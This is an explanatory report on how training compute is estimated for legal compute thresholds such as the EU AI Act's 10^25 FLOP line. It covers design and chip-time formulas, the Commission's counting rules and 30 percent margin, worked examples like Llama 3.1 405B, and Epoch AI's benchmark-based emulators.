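# Keeping Fixed Compute Thresholds Valid When Estimates Replace Direct Measurement

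## Compute thresholds and the ways training compute is found

A compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers of models above the line have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model's risks. The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10^25 operations, and California sets it at 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used 10^26 for its reporting duties, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

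A model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation.

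FLOP counts operations, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs them, and the two are easily confused. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, a chip's rating is the car's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips never run at full speed for long.

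### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They can know its training compute in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives six reasons for using compute, the first being that it tracks risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and more people come to rely on them.

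The other reasons are more practical. Compute is a single quantity that a developer can calculate easily. It is hard to evade, because training with less compute by the same methods produces a worse model, whereas a developer can lower a test score without making the model weaker. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, because reserving tens of thousands of chips takes planning. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, based on a chip rental rate they call optimistic.

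Heim and Koessler call the first reason the most important of the six and perhaps the most controversial. The researcher Sara Hooker disputed it the same year. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and to choose most safety measures based on later tests.

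Their claim that compute is easy to measure needs qualifying, because they note in the same paper that no standard method for measuring it exists. They add that the details are not critical, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. This seems right for identifying frontier models, because at that pace an error by a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. An error of that size matters more to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

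### From a count to an inference

The most direct way to find training compute is to log the operations as the chips carry them out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding processors that would do this. Each would record the computation behind every intermediate result and pass the record on with the result as a verifiable "receipt". An auditor could then trace the finished parameters back to their random starting values and add up the receipts, provided that the bookkeeping prevents double counting. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, judged that the technology for a comparable scheme, with activity logs on the chip and regular inspections, was not yet available. Developers already have software called FLOP profilers, which show how a given design uses its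 parameters. They can profile one training step and multiply by the number of steps, but the total is then partly calculated.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the model's design, without using the log. They multiply the number of operations needed for each piece of training data by the amount of data. Ordinary language models need about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of leading AI developers, rates this approach as more precise than working from chip time. Developers can also use it before training begins. But they often treat the design and the size of the dataset as trade secrets, so outsiders can seldom repeat the calculation.

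Chip time is easier for an outsider to check. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. For language models, that share is usually between 20 and 60 percent. The Frontier Model Forum describes the method as chip-days times peak operations, which, taken literally, would overstate a typical run by a factor of 1.7 to 5. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend chip time as the main method for regulators, because it works the same way for any training technique and reveals little about the design. However, if a chip trains one model while running another, its records do not show which operations belonged to which model.

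A regulator can also estimate training compute less directly, by using a training run's electricity consumption to infer the chip hours and from those the operations. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a cross-check on a developer's own figures, and the AI Act already requires providers to document known or estimated energy consumption. But the conversion from energy to operations depends on the kind of arithmetic used. Erben and colleagues cite an experimental design called BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations and cuts the energy needed for that arithmetic by a factor of roughly 9 to 39. A regulator who applied the usual conversion to such a training run would count far too few operations.

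The least direct method needs nothing from the developer. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so an analyst can also use them to estimate compute from performance, by checking how much compute earlier models needed to reach the same scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Erben and colleagues think this could be useful for spot checks and for finding undeclared training runs. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would prompt further questions.

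Only the logged count is a measurement in the ordinary sense, and the AI Act does not require one. In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission writes that providers "must estimate" their training compute, and it accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent. Erben and colleagues write that neither the design method nor the chip-time method gives the true figure, because driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect how many operations take place. The two results, they write, can differ by up to a factor of two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared rely on self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

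The reliance on estimates comes partly from the reasons for choosing compute as a measure. One of those reasons is that a developer knows the amount before training, when there are no operations to count yet.

### Surrogates, emulators and drift

In measurement science, the measurand is the quantity being measured, which for a compute threshold is the number of operations used in training. Direct measurement is a count or reading of that quantity itself, and a surrogate is anything used in its place. Surrogates include calculations from a model's design, chip time or energy use, and inferences from benchmark scores.

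That last surrogate is also an emulator, a model fitted to a calibration set of earlier systems whose true values were known. The design formula is based on the calculations the chips have to do, and it goes wrong when someone enters a wrong number or applies it to a design it doesn't fit. In a "mixture of experts" model, for example, each token uses only some of the parameters, so the formula must count only those. An emulator is based on a pattern among past models, so it can be wrong even when every input is correct, if the new model was developed differently from the old ones.

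This is called drift, a growing error that arises as new systems become less like the calibration set. Drift is likely with AI models because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute buys, keeps improving. So do the methods that developers apply after the main training run, which Heim and Koessler report can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. An emulator fitted before these gains will overestimate the number of operations used to train newer models. Its calibration set is also weaker than the definition suggests, because developers seldom publish their training compute, so many of the "known" values are themselves calculated from design or chip time.

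### Measurement validity and construct validity

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer's logs show that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. Because of better methods, the model performs like earlier models that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An emulator that estimates compute from performance will therefore give 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold.

The emulator's estimate of training compute is wrong by a factor of six, so it lacks measurement validity, the property of giving the true value of the measurand. But legislators chose 10^26 because they expected models trained with that much compute to have abilities that deserve scrutiny, and this model has the abilities of models trained with well above that amount. The rule does not cover it because its training compute, accurately recorded in the logs, is below the threshold. Construct validity,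 the degree to which the measurand still tracks what the rule is meant to catch, has therefore weakened.

The two can fail separately, and the remedies differ. In this example, better logging would not serve the law's aim. Using the emulator would, but it would replace the compute test that the legislature enacted with a capability test, and a developer who had kept to the stated limit could fairly object. The AI Act deals with the problem more openly. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a provider above the line may argue that its model poses no such risk. The threshold can therefore continue to measure only compute.

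Computation after training also weakens construct validity. Some recent models improve their answers by working on a question for longer, which adds nothing to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the existing threshold regimes and finds that none of them covers this use of compute, called inference. Even a perfect measurement of training compute will therefore miss part of what makes such a model capable.

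### How a fixed line changes its meaning

A threshold can stay at the same number for years while the set of models it covers changes. One cause is random error in compute estimates. If two methods applied in good faith can differ by a factor of two, one may put a model at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.4 × 10^25. These figures fall on opposite sides of the European threshold, so the choice of method decides whether the duties apply. Such errors matter mainly for models near the threshold, where some are wrongly included and others wrongly excluded. If developers can choose their method, the errors will probably stop being random, because developers have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

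Drift shifts the effective threshold in one direction. If an emulator overstates the compute of all new models sixfold, as it did for the model in the example, then a new model it estimates at 10^26 operations actually used about 1.7 × 10^25. The legal threshold is unchanged, but it now applies to models with a sixth of the compute it used to require. More data will not correct this, because all the new models share the error and it does not average out.

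The remaining cause is that people change what they count, which isn't an error. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent more compute, and at most about 14 percent, in the language models they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek had put about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model into the later stages, so whether to count those stages already mattered more.

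Experts also disagree about synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it if the data could also train other models. The European Commission counts that compute when the data is not public, and it includes discarded samples, so a provider who generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100. A model near the 10^25 threshold could therefore be above it under one rule and below it under the other, even if both calculations are correct.

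The choice of unit can also change the count. The American order counted "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead, in case developers one day train with other arithmetic. Under a literal reading of the Act, a developer who switched to integer operations could do the same amount of work and report fewer FLOP.

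## The European Union's 10^25 line and its two permitted estimates

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A recital to the Act describes this compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against theft and attack.

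An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to find the number. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

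The European Commission's download page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. A law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 18 July 2026 in one paragraph and 28 April 2026 in another. The rules it describes are all in the 2025 text, and its July date differs from the Commission's only in the year, so this is more likely a mistake than a sign of a revised edition. The European Union did amend the Act itself in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

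### The lower line at 10^23

A provider first has to determine whether its model is a general-purpose model. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, which a small company may find hard to judge. The Commission's indicative criterion is therefore that a model probably qualifies if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

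The number is based on a recital in which legislators wrote that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. To convert that into compute, the Commission calculated figures for eight unnamed models of roughly this size, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission's draft had proposed a line of 10^22. The Commission raised it after removing several models that academics and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

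Eight models are weak evidence for a precise line, and they do not divide neatly around it. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23, while one with 600 million falls above it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. An image generator is above the line only because the Commission assumed that its chips ran at 50 percent of a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. Its developer had disclosed 200,000 hours on A100 chips, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at that rate. At 40 percent, the same chip hours give 8.6 × 10^22.

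Errors of this kind do limited harm at the lower line of 10^23 FLOP, because a model's actual capabilities decide whether it is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 is one if it can handle a wide range of tasks. At 10^25, by contrast, a provider needs the Commission's agreement to escape the presumption.

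### Notification, rebuttal and amendment

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that its model will cross it. The Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the line, the provider notifies the Commission then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the line while on the market if its provider keeps training it.

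The notification contains the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. Providers send it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues also proposed notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. They warned that regulators would have to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold. Under the Commission's wording, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that crossing the line is "reasonably likely". This leaves room for judgement, and an estimate made at that stage is a forecast that can prove wrong if the run is longer or the dataset larger than planned.

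A provider can use the same notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. It would usually argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures do not support the argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof of its absence. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

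The Commission also uses the compute estimate here to consider how far a model is above the line. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has an easier case to make than one at 10^26, so a method that gives a higher estimate would make a provider's case harder.

A provider that underestimates its compute may fail to notify the Commission when it should. The Commission can then itself classify the model and may fine the provider. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, not from the date of the Commission's decision.

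Article 51 also lets the Commission move the line by delegated act, a procedure for amending specified parts of a law without passing the whole law again, although Parliament and the member states' governments can object. The stated purpose is to keep the thresholds in step with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve, but which way they should move is less obvious. Rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower the line. But leading developers also use more compute each year, so a fixed line covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it.

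The choice depends on the line's purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly hard to tie a compute figure to a fixed level of ability. The Commission likewise reads "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises over time. Both views imply that the line should rise as the frontier advances. Erben and colleagues favour regular reviews and admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

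### What providers must count

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. At the 10^23 line, it means the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. At the 10^25 line, it means cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. A model trained largely on text that its developer generated can therefore have a different correct total for each line.

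The table shows how the Commission treats the main activities at the higher line.

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training of any existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
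| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model from whose outputs this model learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that grades answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The exclusion for larger models matters a great deal in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent". Suppose the parent has 400 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens of unpublished text, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The student has 8 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens, including the parent's text, takes another 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the line, although some of its ability comes from the parent's much larger training run.

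If the developer instead builds the student by trimming a copy of the parent's parameters, the parent's 4 × 10^25 FLOP would count in full and put the student over the line. So the Commission counts earlier compute when a model inherits parameters but ignores most of it when a model learns from another's outputs. A practical argument for this distinction is that a developer that trains on someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it. But the distinction also makes the count a less reliable indicator of capability.

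The exclusion for research has a similar effect. A developer could spend 10^25 FLOP on experiments to find a better training method and then use it in a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the final run counts, provided that the developer used nothing from the experiments in the model except what it learned.

### Models that someone else modifies

The Commission treats a company that modifies a model it did not train as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. It again uses compute as the indicator, so the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use that much compute.

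The line is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. An absolute line would let the owner of a small model add far more data than the owner of a large one.

A company that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it uses a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, ten times as much as a company that does not. Customers therefore face a stricter limit if the original developer keeps this figure secret.

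The relative line also seems to leave a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company added only 22 percent to the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative criterion, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. Neither company clearly has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities.

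### The design formula

The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. The Commission's two formulas count multiplications and additions, each as one operation, but not copying a number from one place to another, which "assignment" would include if taken literally. The Commission adds that all operations count equally whatever their precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, though it takes much less circuitry and energy.

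The annex describes two ways to estimate the total and lets providers use others. One works from the model's design. A model is trained in passes: in a forward pass it makes a prediction from a piece of data, and in a backward pass the software works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of full passes multiplied by the number of operations in each. For large "dense" language models, in which every token passes through every parameter, this comes to approximately

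C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of the two passes. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the software has to work out how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the numbers flowing between the layers.

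D counts every token each time the developer uses it in training. In one of the Commission's eight examples, the developer made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Entering the size of the dataset instead would make the result 164 times too low.

The formula omits part of the computation in attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others in its context. The omitted part grows with the length of the context. In a standard design, it adds a fraction of roughly n / (12 × d) to the total, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For a model with a width of 16,000, a context of 8,000 tokens adds only about 4 percent, but using contexts of 128,000 tokens throughout training would add about 67 percent.

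The European Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, which requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the context length. But any model with a billion parameters easily meets that condition, even with a context of a million tokens. The arithmetic supports a comparison with the model's width instead, so the footnote probably names the wrong quantity. A provider who relied on it could use the formula for long-context training where the estimate is well off.

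The short formula produces larger errors for mixture-of-experts models, because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and each token uses only some of them. For a model with 600 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold. If each token uses only 40 billion of those parameters, counting just those gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. The Commission offers the short formula only for some dense models, so a provider of a mixture-of-experts model should use the general version and count the operations in each pass.

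Reinforcement learning causes an error in the other direction, making the formula undercount. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer trains on the useful ones. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, while training on it takes six. Suppose the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains on 10 of them. For each parameter and each token of answer length, the writing takes 200 operations and the training 60. If D includes only the tokens used for training, the formula counts 60 of the 260 operations, or 23 percent.

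The discarded answers appear to count under the Commission's rule for unpublished synthetic data, so a provider needs to record how much data its model generated as well as how much the model was trained on. Outsiders will struggle to check the figure. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have published details of its training methods or how it divided its compute among them.

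### The chip-time formula

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilisation, the average share of peak speed they achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If the provider used several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each kind.

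A provider can take N and L from its records and H from the manufacturer. U, the utilisation, is harder to determine, partly because the term has more than one meaning. Monitoring software often reports utilisation as the share of time in which a chip was doing anything. A chip that spends much of its time moving data can be busy 100 percent of the time while doing arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak rate. A provider that entered 100 percent for U instead of 40 percent would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.5.

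Even an accurate count of the chip's operations can overstate the compute that providers must report. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chip performs about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The Commission says providers need not count the repeated work, but a utilisation figure based on all the chip's operations would include it and make the estimate a third too high.

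A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. Suppose a provider switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and finishes the same training in half the time. The number of operations is unchanged, so under the Commission's rule the training compute is too. But if the provider still uses 989 trillion as the peak and leaves the utilisation unchanged, the estimate falls by half. The provider has to use the peak speed (H) for the precision the chips used, and measure utilisation (U) against that same peak.

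Chip time also includes failed stretches of training that the developer had to repeat, which contributed nothing to the final model, and safety tests, which need not count. In reinforcement learning, chips usually achieve lower utilisation when the model is writing answers than when it is training, so applying the pre-training utilisation figure to all the hours would overstate the compute used in the later stages. The chip-time formula does at least include these stages, whereas someone using the design formula can leave them out without noticing.

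### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough about it for outsiders to try both formulas. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The design formula gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time. Multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is N × L in the formula. With a utilisation of 40 percent, the result is

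(1.11 × 10^11) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second figure is about 16 percent higher. Both are well above 10^25, so the choice of method does not affect whether the presumption applies. Part of the gap may come from attention, which the first calculation leaves out, and part from chip hours spent on interrupted or repeated work. A different utilisation rate could also explain the whole gap, since the two results would be equal at 34.5 percent. At the 50 percent the Commission assumed in its examples, the chip-time estimate would be 5.5 × 10^25, or 45 percent above the design figure.

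The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the design requires by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The chip-time formula then already includes the design formula, so an error in the design formula affects both estimates. A regulator who wanted an independent check would need utilisation readings from the chips themselves, and would have to subtract the repeated calculations.

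The gap between the methods does matter to anyone modifying the model. A third of the design estimate is about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of the chip-time estimate is about 1.46 × 10^25. A company that used 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP for further training would therefore become the provider of a new model under the design estimate but not under the chip-time estimate.

### What the 30 percent margin does at the line

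The Commission sets its 30 percent margin relative to the reported estimate, so if a provider reports R, the true value should lie between 0.7 × R and 1.3 × R. Whether that range includes the threshold depends on how close R is to it:

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Range of the true value (FLOP) | Side of the 10^25 line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
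| 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.82 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

If a reported value falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 / 1.3) and about 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 / 0.7), the true figure could be on either side of the line.

The Commission requires a provider to notify it if the provider's estimate meets the threshold. A provider that estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore does not have to notify, even though the true value could be as high as 1.29 × 10^25 within the permitted error. The provider should document its assumptions and uncertainties, but without a notification the Commission may not know that the model is close to the threshold, and so may have no reason to ask for them. A guard band, a margin beside the threshold, would be one way to bring such models to its attention.

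The margin also lets a provider choose a convenient method. If a model's true training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, estimates of 9.3 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 are both within the margin. The guidelines call for the provider's "best judgement", which should rule out the lower figure if the provider believes the higher one, but a regulator would find it hard to prove what the provider believed.

Two acceptable estimates of the same model's compute can differ by a factor of at most 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.86. If the design and chip-time estimates differ by the full factor of two that Erben and colleagues think possible, at least one of them must be outside the margin, and the provider has to find out which before it can rely on either.

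Whether a provider can meet the margin depends largely on utilisation. If a provider assumes 50 percent and gets everything else right, its estimate is within 30 percent of the truth as long as real utilisation was between 35 and 65 percent. Language-model training often falls below that range, so a provider near the line needs to measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

Llama 3.1 405B was already far above the uncertain range in 2024, so the uncertainty mainly affects smaller developers whose models are only now approaching 10^25 FLOP, and companies that keep training a model that is just below the threshold.

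## Inferring undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores

Both of the European Commission's formulas need figures that a developer can keep private: parameters and tokens for one, chips and hours for the other. Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training details of Claude Opus 4.6 when it released the model in February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In such cases, a researcher, or a regulator looking for models that developers have not reported, has to estimate training compute from other public information.

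The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) use part of this database to forecast how many models will cross the legal thresholds. They call that part the most comprehensive public dataset they know of.

### Epoch's methods and grades

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise, Epoch uses the design method or the chip-time method. It prefers the design method, according to its database documentation, *Estimation*, because the chip-time method usually requires a guess at utilisation. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI disclosed about 2,500 days of V100 chip time but not the number format. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, because a large company had trained the model in 2020, and 30 percent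 utilisation. From these it estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its training cost when chip time is undisclosed. Anthropic had indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the cost was $30 million and H100 chips rented for $2 an hour, the budget would cover 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. A rental price of $4 an hour would halve this estimate, and 8-bit arithmetic could double it. Epoch AI used the cost to place the model between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10^25 as its estimate, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

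Epoch also grades its estimates, and each grade stands for a confidence interval that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The grades are easiest to compare in log10, where a step of 1 is a factor of ten and a step of 0.3 is about a factor of two. On a bell curve, 90 percent of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. An interval of a factor of three either way extends 0.477 in log10 on each side, so it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.477/1.645, or 0.29.

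The examples of evidence in the table come from Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's figures.

| Grade | 90 percent interval | Standard deviation in log10 | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | A technical paper that gives the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, the size of a data centre |
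| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

The grade describes the least certain of training compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model with well-documented compute can still be graded Speculative. Epoch AI adopted the 90 percent definition in a revision recorded in its *Changelog*, so a grade quoted from an older copy may mean something else.

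These intervals are wide by the Commission's standard. If an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29, the chance that the true value falls within 30 percent of it is only about 36 percent. For a Speculative estimate, the chance is about 12 percent. Many Confident entries must be more accurate than the 36 percent figure implies, because that grade also covers totals that developers reported.

### Reading compute off a score

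If a model's design, training data and hardware are all unknown, benchmark scores may be the only evidence of its training compute. In January 2025, Epoch AI used such scores to estimate the training compute of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a study of trends in China and elsewhere. Epoch called these estimates more speculative than most of its others.

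Epoch estimates a model's undisclosed training compute with an emulator, calibrated on models such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4 that were tested on the same benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that relates score to the logarithm of compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a typical calibration model would have needed to reach the undisclosed model's score.

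The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. A simple version is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

where S is the share of questions the model answers correctly, x is log10 of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives the formula the analyst needs:

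x = m + (1 / k) × ln(S / (1 − S))

Suppose the calibration models give m = 25 and k = 0.68. In the middle of this curve, ten times the compute adds about 17 percentage points. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain) reports roughly the same trend for MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. If a new model scores 71 percent, then ln(0.71 / 0.29) is 0.895. Dividing by 0.68 gives 1.32, and adding 25 gives x = 26.32, or about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

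A small error in a benchmark score produces a large error in the compute estimate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Denain found that scores rise only about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone can easily shift a score by 3.5 points, which at that rate corresponds to a factor of two in compute.

Epoch reduces this noise by combining many benchmarks, and it checks whether its estimates hold up when some scores are left out. Combining benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each benchmark has an independent error of 0.5 in log10, and all of them also have a shared error of 0.3 because the developer trained the model unusually well. Ten benchmarks bring the total error down to 0.34 and forty to 0.31, but no number of benchmarks brings it below 0.3. Leaving out scores does not reveal the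 shared error when the models in the check come from the same generation as the rest.

The estimate also depends on the direction of the fit. Epoch predicts scores from compute, then inverts the fitted curve to estimate compute. An analyst could instead predict compute from scores, which pulls every estimate towards the average of the calibration set. If that average is 10^25 and the correlation between log compute and the transformed score is 0.9, the estimate for the model at 2 × 10^26 falls to about 1.1 × 10^26. Both are standard statistical procedures, and the choice between them could decide whether a model near a legal threshold is judged to be above it.

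Epoch's procedure ends by adding other information about the developer's resources. Suppose a cost estimate for the same model gave 5 × 10^25 FLOP and was as uncertain as the benchmark estimate of 2 × 10^26. Averaging the logarithms would give a combined estimate of 10^26. If the two errors were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the combined standard deviation would be 0.21.

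Epoch warns against using the imputed figures to study how benchmarks relate to compute, and it labels them so that users can filter them out. The warning also applies to anyone fitting a new emulator, because an imputed model lies close to the curve by construction. Adding it to the calibration set makes the fit look tighter without adding information.

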